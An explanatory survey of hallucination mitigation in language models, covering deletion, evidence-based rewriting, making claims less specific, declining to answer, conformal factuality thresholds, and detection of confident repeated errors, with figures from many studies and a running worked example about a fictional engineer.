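A detector reduces hallucination only if a flag changes what the reader gets. The system can delete the flagged claim, rewrite it from evidence, make it less specific, or decline to answer. Suppose a checker has compared the answer about Mara Lindqvist with the register and flagged the year and the birthplace. Each action then produces a different answer:

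| Action | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Delete | She designed the Orsa bridge. |
| Rewrite | She was born in 1886, in Gävle, and designed the Orsa bridge. |
| Make less specific | She was born in Sweden in the 1880s and designed the Orsa bridge. |
| Decline | I can't answer this reliably. |

All four avoid the two errors, but only the rewritten answer gives the exact date and place. Rewriting is also the riskiest, because the new details can be wrong too.

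### Deleting the claim

Deleting a flagged claim adds no new claims, but it can remove supported information along with the error. In one example from *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a claim combined an unsupported date with a detail that the source supported. Deleting the claim removed both, while replacing it with a sentence from the source or having a language model rewrite it kept the supported detail.

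Three language models judged the results, and each found fewer hallucinated answers after every kind of repair. Their estimates differed so widely that the size of the improvement is uncertain. Replacing a claim can also change the point being made. In one example, a supported sentence about the menu replaced a claim about the ambiance, and the measure of retained text still counted the new sentence as kept content.

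### Rewriting from evidence

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built an early system that researches a finished text and then edits it:

1. A language model writes questions that cover everything in the text.
2. The system searches the web for each question and keeps the most relevant four-sentence passage.
3. The model states the answer that the text implies and the answer that the passage implies, and decides whether they agree.
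4. If they disagree, the model edits the text as little as possible. The system rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or half the text.

The third step prevents needless edits. Without it, the system edited a statement that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. It changed the cause to ships' ballast water because the search had found a page about how ballast water spreads invasive species in general.

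An editor could get a perfect score for support by replacing the text with any web page it found. Gao and colleagues therefore measured preservation as well as support. Their preservation score is zero if the edit changes the text's intent, and otherwise falls as more characters are changed. The table shows results for answers that PaLM, a Google model of the time, gave to real Google queries.

| Editor | Sentences fully supported, before and after | Preservation |
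|---|---|---|
| EFEC, trained on Wikipedia | 35.4% → 48.3% | 10.4 |
| LaMDA's built-in reviser | 18.3% → 30.4% | 21.1 |
| RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 83.1 |

EFEC often cut a whole passage down to one sentence, which is easier to support. RARR kept most of the text, but more than half of its sentences still lacked full support, partly because it tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, including invented ones.

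Some of RARR's edits made true statements false. One text correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC, but RARR changed this to MeTV after finding a page about reruns. It also corrected the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. After the edits, PaLM could extract the right short answer from the factual texts about 5% more often, but accuracy fell slightly on texts that reasoned towards a yes-or-no answer.

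### Having the model check itself

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced Chain-of-Verification, which needs no search. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in it, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but when asked where she was born, it answered Chicago.

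The method depends on models being more accurate when they answer questions about one fact at a time. When Llama 65B, the model used in the main tests, listed names, only about 17% were correct, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions about individual names correctly. It tended to repeat its mistakes when the prompt included the draft, so the better versions of the method leave the draft out when the model answers the questions.

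For biographies, this raised the FActScore from 55.9% to 63.7%, and adding a step that compares each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%. The average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3 overall. Multiplying these figures suggests that a typical biography lost about half a supported fact and nearly four unsupported ones.

The trade-off was worse for lists of people by profession and birthplace. The best version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call this reduction relatively small.

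The method can also confirm a wrong answer, because its only evidence is the model's own knowledge, as *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out.

### A rewriter in production

*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Microsoft used in its products, mainly to compare outputs with their source documents. One of its three detectors looks for names, dates and other entities absent from the source, the second is an NLI model, and the third marks unsupported spans of words. A set of decision trees, trained on about 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, combines their results into one score. GPT-4 then rewrites the flagged text.

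The rewriter's instructions involve a trade-off between quality and output length. When GPT-4 reasoned at length and rewrote the whole text, it fixed 66.0% of the hallucinations and produced 587 tokens on average. When it reasoned less and rewrote only the flagged sentences, it fixed 44.7% and produced 130 tokens on average. GPT-4 also judged both results.

In a human check of 630 bullet points from summaries, 15 of the 25 points the system had flagged contained hallucinations, and rewriting fixed ten of those 15. So only 40% of the flags led to a successful repair. The check didn't cover what rewriting did to the ten flagged points that were correct, or how many errors the detectors had missed.

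In a month of live traffic, a version that only detected hallucinations blocked 3.2% of outputs. With the rewriter, the share fell to 0.58%, so about four in five flagged outputs no longer had to be blocked. The human check found a lower repair rate, which suggests that some rewritten text passes the system's detectors but is still wrong. Rewriting delayed the few outputs that needed it by up to several seconds.

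### Errors that corrections introduce

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) measures the damage more directly. A verifier compared answers with European heart-disease guidelines, and a rewriter revised each rejected claim until the verifier accepted it or the system stopped revising it. An audit of 160 cases then traced what happened to the claims.

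The original claim was a hallucination in 59 cases. The system fully corrected 38 of these and narrowed eight more, but in four the correction did harm. False alarms caused more damage. In 15 cases the verifier rejected a correct claim and the rewriter turned it into an error. In another 11, the claim was medically defensible but absent from the guidelines, and the rewriter weakened it until the verifier accepted it.

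The final answers still contained 49 genuine errors among the claims the verifier rejected. Corrections introduced 17 of these errors (35%). Scoring only the original answers would have missed those 17.

Checking the rewritten text with another model may not catch such damage. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested language models on small edits that altered a passage's meaning, such as changing "often" to "always" in "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". The models saw each edit both on its own and within a broader rewrite. Each model wrongly approved the change more often in the broader rewrite, by 23 to 60 percentage points. The worst model, Gemma, approved 61 of 77 altered passages.

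With a checklist, Gemma still approved 19 of 80, but the other three models approved at most one each. A rewriter that changes only the flagged words is therefore easier to check, and the checker should look for specific changes rather than make an overall judgment.

### Making a claim less specific

A system can often replace a doubtful claim with a broader version instead of deleting it. This is particularly useful for short answers because, as *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) explains, deletion works poorly when the whole answer is a single claim. If a user asks only for Lindqvist's year of birth, deleting "1884" leaves nothing, while "in the 1880s" is still useful.

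Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, call this approach Selective Abstraction. Their system splits an answer into atomic claims and prompts the model to state its confidence in each one. For every claim rated below a threshold, the model writes increasingly general versions and rates those too. The system keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none. The model then combines the selected claims into a new text.

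With a threshold of 85%, for example, the system might receive these versions of Lindqvist's birth year:

| Version | Stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Born in 1884 | 50% |
| Born in the mid-1880s | 80% |
| Born in the 1880s | 90% |
| Born in the nineteenth century | 99% |

It would choose "born in the 1880s". The confidence figures are invented, and real ones may be wrong. If the model outputs 98% confidence in Uppsala, the birthplace stays unchanged.

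To compare this with deletion, Goren and colleagues needed a measure of how much information a vaguer claim retains. They count how many known entities fit it:

I(c) = 1 − log(number that fit c) / log(number of the same type)

Wikidata listed about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information value of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. In this experiment, coverage is the share of the original answer's information that remains. The information values depend on whom Wikidata includes, so they are only a rough guide to what a reader would miss.

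They tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on the FActScore biographies and on LongFact, a set of open-ended questions from 38 subject areas. They raised the threshold step by step and measured the area under the curve of error rate against coverage, where a smaller area is better. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, abstraction reduced the area by an average of 21% on the biographies and 13% on LongFact. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on the biographies.

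A closer competitor let the model revise each doubtful claim freely, without an ordered series of versions. Abstraction reduced the area by only 7% and 8% relative to this method, and for one model on the biographies it did very slightly worse. So most of the benefit comes from revising individual claims instead of deleting them, and the ordered series adds a little more.

The other five baselines each produce one answer rather than a curve. The table shows how many percentage points lower the error rate was with abstraction at the same coverage, averaged over the five models.

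| Alternative | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for an answer only as specific as the model is sure | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Merge five sampled answers | 16.2 | 26.1 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 15.6 | 20.6 |
| One round of self-revision | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| Four rounds of self-revision | 19.5 | 18.5 |

Human and automated raters generally preferred the abstracted answers to the originals, though the strength of that preference varied by model. Abstraction doesn't make a weak model reliable. For gpt-oss-20b on the biographies, the area fell only from 71 to 59 on a scale of 0 to 100. Readers also can't tell from the vaguer wording that something is missing unless the system marks the change.

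### Declining to answer

Declining to answer is the simplest action and needs no evidence. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tried it in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* on Apple's on-device model, which has about three billion parameters and is available to app developers. The model's own confidence averaged nearly 99% on factual questions and didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that used 15 visible features of the answers, such as length, hedging and readability, had an AUROC of only 0.55, so readers are unlikely to notice the errors.

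Pandey and colleagues built a system that drew five samples per question and declined to answer when the samples disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, the share with a confident wrong answer fell from 57.3% to 4.9%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from 42.7% to 82.8%. But the system answered only 28.2% of the questions.

The model originally gave 44 right answers and 59 wrong ones. After the check, the system withheld 54 of the wrong answers but also 20 of the right ones, nearly half. That left 24 right answers and five wrong ones. The resulting 82.8% accuracy is imprecise because it is based on only 29 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 92%.

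Declining to answer worked better on questions with a false premise, such as those about something that doesn't exist. The share of the 76 questions that got a confident, invented answer fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. Declining had no downside here because it was always an acceptable response.

The number of correct answers lost depends heavily on the model. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to open models on the TriviaQA questions. The table gives correct and wrong answers as percentages of all questions and includes the on-device model's figures for comparison.

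| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Wrong answers avoided per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 → 74.0 | 22.0 → 11.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 → 54.9 | 32.2 → 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.5 → 14.8 | 40.5 → 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 → 58.4 | 14.8 → 2.1 | 0.6 |
| On-device model | 42.7 → 23.3 | 57.3 → 4.9 | 2.7 |

Llama gave up more right answers than wrong ones. That can still be worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and declining is worth 0, then a system should answer only when its probability of being right, p, satisfies

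p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 80%. Declining improves the overall result for Llama if this ratio, c, is above about 1.7, and for Gemma 2 9B if it is above about 0.3. Different choices might therefore be reasonable for a quiz app and a medical service that use the same model.

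### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

All these actions depend on a threshold, and it is usually hard to know in advance how many errors a given threshold will let through. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts a statistical technique called conformal prediction to choose the threshold. The method works with any confidence score for individual claims, including the share of samples that contain the claim, and needs only the model's text.

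The procedure first requires a calibration set, which is a set of questions like those the system will face:

1. The model answers the n calibration questions. The system splits the answers into claims and scores each one, and people label every claim true or false.
2. For each answer, the system records the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or the minimum score if every claim is true. Deleting all claims up to that score would leave no false ones.
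3. The system sorts the n recorded scores and takes the k-th smallest as its threshold, where α is the permitted error rate and k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, the system deletes every claim that doesn't score above the threshold, and a language model joins the rest into a text.

With nine calibration answers and a permitted error rate of 20%, k is 10 × 0.8, or 8. Suppose the nine recorded scores are 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The eighth smallest is 0.70, so the system keeps only claims that score above 0.70.

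The reason this works is simple. If the new question comes from the same pool as the nine others, its own score from step 2 is equally likely to have any of the ten possible ranks, assuming no ties. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest, and then the threshold is high enough to remove every false claim. In general,

P(every claim that remains is true) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee applies to whole answers, so it is stricter than a guarantee that 80% of claims are true. But it is an average over random draws of both the calibration questions and the new question, so it does not give each answer an 80% chance of being error-free. For example, if three quarters of the questions are about famous people and 95% of those answers are error-free, the share of error-free answers about obscure people could be as low as 35% and the average would still be 80%.

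Scored by their share of the ten samples, the claims in the Lindqvist answer get 0.5 for the year, 1.0 for the birthplace and 0.8 for the bridge. The threshold of 0.70 removes the false year but keeps the false birthplace, Uppsala. The guarantee allows this because up to one answer in five may contain an error. Lowering α to 10%, the strictest level possible with nine calibration answers, raises the threshold to 0.90, which removes the true claim about the bridge and still keeps the false birthplace.

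Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets and scored each claim by how many of five extra samples contained it. On biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers without a false or unverifiable claim from about 25% to 80%. The share rose by about 15 points on Google queries, with a quarter of the claims removed, and by about the same on mathematics problems, with a tenth removed. When they repeatedly split each dataset in half, the share was close to the target on average but varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine points. Someone who calibrates once on 25 questions could therefore end up well below the target.

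The guarantee also assumes that the labels are right and that joining the remaining claims adds no new ones. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) questions the second assumption, because filtered answers are often incomplete and a language model that smooths over the gaps may invent something. Its method calibrates how the system samples complete answers, so nothing has to be deleted afterwards. The selective abstraction system also has a calibrated version, which aims to limit the share of claims that are false instead of the chance that an answer contains any false claims. Over repeated tests, its error rate varied but was usually close to the target.

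### When the guarantee fails or says little

An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. Suppose the target is for 90% of answers to be free of errors, and out of 100 questions a system returns nothing for 60, an answer without errors for 30 and an answer with an error for ten. The system meets the target, but a quarter of its non-empty answers contain an error. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore also measured how often the filter left any text and whether that text was enough to answer the question. At strict targets, the filter often left little or nothing, even though the models had received reference texts with the information they needed.

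The guarantee can fail when the new answers differ from the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims from GPT-4 and applied them to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. Filtering with some entailment-based scores still met the target, but only by removing far more true claims, and it didn't meet the target consistently with other models.

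In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply as the number of false claims grew. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but the stricter threshold left many more answers empty. An operator would also have to know roughly how many such claims to expect, because calibrating with too few left the share well below the target.

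A change in settings may require a new threshold even when the model and the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) covers eight small models on four datasets under different temperatures and levels of quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory). Tests that used identical settings for calibration and deployment substantially overstated how reliable the systems would be after a change. An operator who runs an open model can recalibrate whenever the settings change. A customer of a commercial service may not know when they change, so it is safest to label a new sample of answers regularly and check whether the error rate is still within the limit.

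## False answers that the model repeats with confidence

All ten samples about Mara Lindqvist falsely give Uppsala as the birthplace. If the model also gives Uppsala a token probability of 0.999, neither agreement nor probability scores can detect the error. Suppose the model gives Paris the same probability as the capital of France. The two answers then have practically the same entropy and expected share of the votes, so no threshold on these scores can flag Uppsala without also flagging Paris.

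Drawing more samples doesn't help. Ten samples would all contain Uppsala about 99% of the time. A thousand samples would include another town about 63% of the time, but a thousand answers about France would include another city just as often. More samples give a better estimate of the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, but here it assigns nearly all the probability to a wrong answer.

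Such errors also limit how well a detector can do on a whole test set. If every sample agrees for a share q of the false answers, those answers get the lowest possible risk score and can at best tie with the correct ones, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − q/2

In the tests by Pawar and colleagues, q ranged from 39% to 99% for GPT-5.4, depending on the dataset, so the cap on standard semantic entropy ranged from about 0.8 down to about 0.5. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors repeated in every sample stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow, and that four representative detection methods all perform poorly on them.

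### Four types of false answer

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts false answers into four types by whether the samples agree and whether the model gives the answer's tokens a high probability.

| Type | Samples | Token probabilities | Signals that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Disagree | High | Sample comparison, judge |
| Entrenched | Agree | High | Judge with independent training |
| Confabulation | Disagree | Low | Sample comparison, token probabilities, judge |
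| Knotted | Agree | Low | Token probabilities, judge |

A judge here is a language model that rates an answer from its own knowledge. Lindqvist's birth year is a confabulation because the model gives 1884 a probability of only 0.5, while her birthplace is entrenched, with a probability of 0.999. Drift can happen when a model's chains of reasoning end in different years but it writes each year with near certainty. A knotted answer can result simply from drawing few samples. If an answer has a probability of 0.8, five samples will all give it 33% of the time, but ten will do so only 11% of the time.

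An answer's type also depends on the thresholds. Chauhan set these separately for each model and dataset, using the correct labels, so the same answer could change type in another test.

### How well the signals did

Chauhan tested 15 scores on three models, with 500 questions from each of four datasets. PopQA contains questions about famous and obscure subjects. HaluEval was built to provoke hallucinations, and the questions from SelfAware have no answer. The table gives the AUROC of the best score of each kind.

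| Questions | Model | Sample comparison | Token probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| HaluEval | Llama-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| HaluEval | GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| PopQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
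| PopQA | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| SelfAware | Llama-3-8B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SelfAware | GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| SelfAware | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

On trivia, the best scores fell from 0.79–0.84 for Llama to 0.65–0.68 for GPT-4o. Chauhan attributes this to a larger share of entrenched errors in stronger models. That may be right for trivia, but on PopQA the best score rose slightly, from 0.77 for Llama to 0.80 for GPT-4o. All these figures are slightly inflated because Chauhan picked the best scores on the test data.

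The judges were also less useful than the taxonomy suggests, although a judge from another company can in principle catch an entrenched error. The best judge of GPT-4o's trivia answers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an AUROC of 0.65, which was no better than that of the other signals.

On the unanswerable questions, the models confidently invented an answer 88% to 93% of the time, and most scores were close to chance. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores were below 0.5. The score for P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is true, fell from 0.68 on trivia to 0.33, so P(True) tended to be higher for inventions than for appropriate responses. These figures are imprecise because only 36 to 60 responses per model counted as correct.

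Chauhan classifies 62% to 72% of the answers to these questions as entrenched. For GPT-4o and Gemini, this is weak evidence of repetition, because the sample comparison gave the same value for every question and so put all their answers in the "agree" half of the taxonomy.

Some repeated answers are default guesses rather than misconceptions from the training data. When asked for the occupation of an obscure person, a model may output "politician" every time because that is the most common answer to such questions. Uppsala could likewise be the model's default answer for a Swedish engineer it has no information about.

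White-box methods may detect some of these errors. A simple classifier on an early layer of Llama-3-8B reached 0.63 on the unanswerable questions. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) proposes measuring how a model's gradients respond to small changes in the question.

### More near-certain errors after post-training

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to make confident errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training on about 22,000 factual questions. They counted an answer as near-certain if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The original models each gave 38 to 104 near-certain wrong answers, and the post-trained models each gave 560 to 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times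 as many.

Near-certain correct answers also became more common, so the share of near-certain answers that were wrong is more informative. The published counts imply that this share rose from 3–4% to 11–26%. After post-training, near-certain answers were still wrong much less often than answers overall, of which 52–62% were wrong, but high probability was a much weaker sign of correctness than before.

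Chat formatting explains part of the increase. Without it, three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as their base models. The ratio depends on the setup. For Qwen3-8B with chat formatting, it was 35 in the main comparison and 10 in this one.

Huang and colleagues attribute these confident errors to preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. The standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two answers' probabilities, however wide it already is. A model can therefore become more certain without learning any facts. Capping the gap requires retraining the model, but on Mistral 7B it reduced errors made with near certainty by 2.4% compared with ordinary DPO after one pass through the data and by 35% after eight.

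Resampling exposed few of these errors. When the researchers drew ten more answers for each near-certain error, the same false name kept recurring in 68.4% of cases. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the original models and 0.51 on the post-trained ones. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, voting among ten samples removed only 6.8% of near-certain errors while keeping 97% of correct answers.

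The sampling settings probably exaggerate how stable the errors are. For the ten extra answers, the researchers used top-p sampling with a limit of 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 0.9. If one token has a probability above 0.9, the software can't choose any other, so many near-certain answers were bound to repeat. An AUROC of 0.51 is also far below the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found with models that included Llama 2 chat, so it shouldn't be taken as typical of post-trained models.

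### Consistent models and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that more consistent models were less reliable in medicine, so consistency is a poor guide to choosing a model there. They measured whether a model accepts its own work when it checks it, which differs from agreement among samples. In one test, the model writes an example of a concept and then judges whether the example is valid.

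The researchers scored ten models on 12 such tests and compared the scores with how often each model reproduced mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Across 440 combinations of model and medical concept, higher consistency was associated with more mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions. Consistency is measured from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), and their estimate implies that a 0.2 increase goes with about 25% higher odds of a mistake.

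The pattern holds between models but not within a single model, where consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The study is therefore a reason not to choose a model for its consistency, but it doesn't show that disagreement among one model's samples is uninformative. It is also observational and covers only ten models. The association weakened substantially without the test on answers with incomplete reasoning, one of 12 in the study. A model that tends to approve everything would also look consistent.

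### Choosing one side of a conflict

A model can also be consistent and confident when its sources disagree. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a filter from three signals: agreement among three samples (A), similarity between the answers to the original question and a rephrased one (P), and the share of the answer's content words that occur in the supplied text (C). The filter blocks an answer if

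S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

is above 0.55.

Ten of the test questions came with two contradictory sources, and the correct response was to decline to answer. The filter let through seven of the ten answers from each model, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models kept answering from one source, so their answers were stable and used words from the text. Even the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, give S = 0.54, which is just low enough to pass.

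Instructing the two models to decline when the evidence was insufficient stopped all ten answers, but it also caused one unnecessary refusal among ten answerable questions. The percentages are rough because there were only ten questions of each kind. Still, the failure is easy to understand, since agreement and word overlap can't show whether a second source contradicts the answer.

### Errors that follow from earlier errors

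In a long answer, one false claim can make the next one look more certain. Suppose a model gives Uppsala and Gävle similar probabilities and happens to write Uppsala. The model then predicts what comes next from text that includes Uppsala, so it writes a sentence about Lindqvist's years at a school there with little uncertainty.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this effect in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first unsupported claim in a run. For the largest model, it averaged 0.255 on the first claims and 0.167 on the later ones. Overall, there were nearly four times as many later claims as first claims, though only about twice as many for the largest model.

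To explain the drop, Chakrabarti compares the model's probability for each possible next token x with that of a stronger model, called the oracle:

δ(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_oracle(x)

Averaging over the tokens the model might write gives

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The first term reflects the average gap between the two models, and the second reflects how much that gap varies from token to token. Chakrabarti calls this variance "risk". The model's own entropy contributes only to the first term, and computing the risk requires the oracle.

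When a model begins a false claim, its entropy, the average gap and the risk all rise. The entropy halves within one token because the text soon reads smoothly again, but the gap and the risk take three to five tokens to halve. During that time the model is confident but still disagrees with the oracle, and another false claim becomes more likely. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the next claim was unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim and about 50% of the time after an unsupported one. Hard topics could explain part of this difference, but unsupported claims still made the next claim more likely to be unsupported in answers that mixed both kinds.

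In a further experiment, Chakrabarti used the oracle to reduce the risk during writing while keeping the average gap fixed. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This is good evidence that the risk contributes to later errors, but the method isn't a practical remedy because it runs a stronger model alongside the first and needs full token probabilities from both.

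The setup is also limited because the oracle is another language model, which can be wrong, and because Claude labelled the claims using web searches. The comparison of semantic entropy also covers only unsupported claims. If entropy falls for true claims later in an answer too, a detector may lose less accuracy than the 28% to 34% suggests.

Chakrabarti's statement that "bigger language models are less reliable" also needs qualification. On one set of open-ended questions, the error rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose by 153%, from 11% at the start of its answers to about 28% at the end. The smallest model's error rate rose from 63% to about 72%. The larger model's error rate rose more in relative terms but was far lower throughout.

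One practical response is to check sentences while the model writes, as Varshney and colleagues did. Another is to ask about each claim in a fresh prompt, but the question must not repeat the error. For example, "What did Lindqvist study in Uppsala?" would put the false town back into the context.

### Rephrasing the question

Some repeated errors depend on the wording of the question. In an example from *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a model repeatedly answered that 3691 is not a prime number, although it is. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the model correctly answered yes.

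SAC3 uses this in three steps:

1. A language model writes ten rephrasings of the question, and the system discards those with a different meaning.
2. The original model answers each rephrasing. A second model can answer them too.
3. A language model compares each new question and answer with the original pair. The risk score is the share of pairs that disagree.

The system compares pairs because a "yes" to one wording can mean the same as a "no" to another.

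Rephrasing raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99 on questions about prime numbers and from 0.56 to nearly 1 on questions about US senators. These tests were artificial because the researchers supplied the false answers themselves, and the right answer was always "yes" for primes and "no" for senators. The gains were smaller on two sets of 250 answers to ordinary factual questions, where AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA and from 0.71 to 0.77 on Natural Questions. Most of the benefit came from the first five rephrasings.

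Another approach is to ask the model to sound unsure or certain and see whether its answer changes. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), a model gave a plaintiff's birth year as 1839 when asked normally and as 1845 when prompted to sound unsure. The correct year was 1813. But the unsure prompt also changed a correct answer from Rachel, Nevada, to Las Vegas, so a change alone doesn't prove an error.

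Rephrasing the question won't expose the error about Lindqvist if the model links her name with Uppsala under every wording. Rephrasing is best at finding errors caused by how a question is worded rather than by what the model has learned.

### Asking a second model

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, estimated how much better a detector could get using only the agreement among one model's samples. They drew ten answers per question, scored how strongly each answer entailed every other, and trained a neural network to predict hallucinations from those scores. Even though it was trained with correct labels, the network barely beat the best existing methods. This suggests that detectors can gain little more from these scores, though a better network might improve slightly on this result.

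They then added a table that compares the model's answers with those of a second model. If E(aᵢ, bⱼ) is the entailment score for one answer from each model, the disagreement between them is

D_cross = 1 − average of E(aᵢ, bⱼ) over all pairs

D_self is the same quantity within the first model's samples. A weighted average of the two did almost as well as a neural network trained on both tables.

For Lindqvist, suppose that ten samples from a second model give 1886 every time, Gävle seven times and Uppsala three times, and the Orsa bridge every time. With an entailment score of 1 for matching answers and 0 for the rest, the results are:

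| Claim | Correct? | D_self | D_cross | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1884 | No | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Born in Uppsala | No | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Designed the Orsa bridge | Yes | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Both false claims now rank above the true one. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest gains in AUROC averaged about 0.10 on two question sets and 0.07 on a third. Detection improved even with a weaker second model.

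To save money, Xue and colleagues also propose consulting the second model only when D_self is in a middle range. The system treats answers with lower values as correct and those with higher values as hallucinated. This kept 95% of the gain while skipping 14% to 28% of the calls. But D_self is zero for the birthplace, so the cheaper version is likely to accept Uppsala without consulting the second model. A system meant to catch confident errors should send at least some of the unanimous answers to the second model.

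A poor second model can also make detection worse. In Zhang and colleagues' test, when the open model Guanaco 33B answered the rephrased questions, AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88 on HotpotQA but fell from 0.77 to 0.73 on Natural Questions. On the senator questions, Guanaco and a smaller model often refused to answer. In a test where every answer was false, the check caught 46% of them with Guanaco and 21% with the smaller model, compared with 97% when GPT-3.5 answered the rephrased questions itself.

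*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) combines both ideas in a system called Finch-Zk. It draws samples from several models with varied prompts, and a judge compares each sentence of the original answer with each sample. On 847 answers with human labels, Finch-Zk had an F1 of 65.1% for whole answers and 49.2% for single sentences, compared with 62.0% and 46.8% for SelfCheckGPT.

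Taking all the samples from Claude 4 Sonnet instead of several models lowered F1 by about three points for whole answers and by less than one for sentences. The answers being checked date from 2023, before Claude 4 existed, so even the Claude-only version compared them with a different model's output. The test therefore shows a small benefit from using several outside models instead of one, but doesn't measure the benefit of adding a second model.

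Finch-Zk also rewrites the sentences it flags. On 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, rewriting them raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 68.2% to 76.8%. Voting among several models instead raised Llama's accuracy to 73.7% but did not improve Claude's, which was 71.2%.

### When models share the error

A second model helps only if it repeats the first model's true answers more often than its false ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unanimous answers are false and that a second model agrees with 90% of the true ones. The result then depends on how often it gives the same false answers:

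| False answers the second model repeats | False answers among those it agrees with | Disagreements that reveal a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 51% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the two models agree on 900 answers, and 10% of those are false, the same share as before, so checking against the second model doesn't help. If the models learned the error from the same web pages, adding a third or fourth model with similar training would change little.

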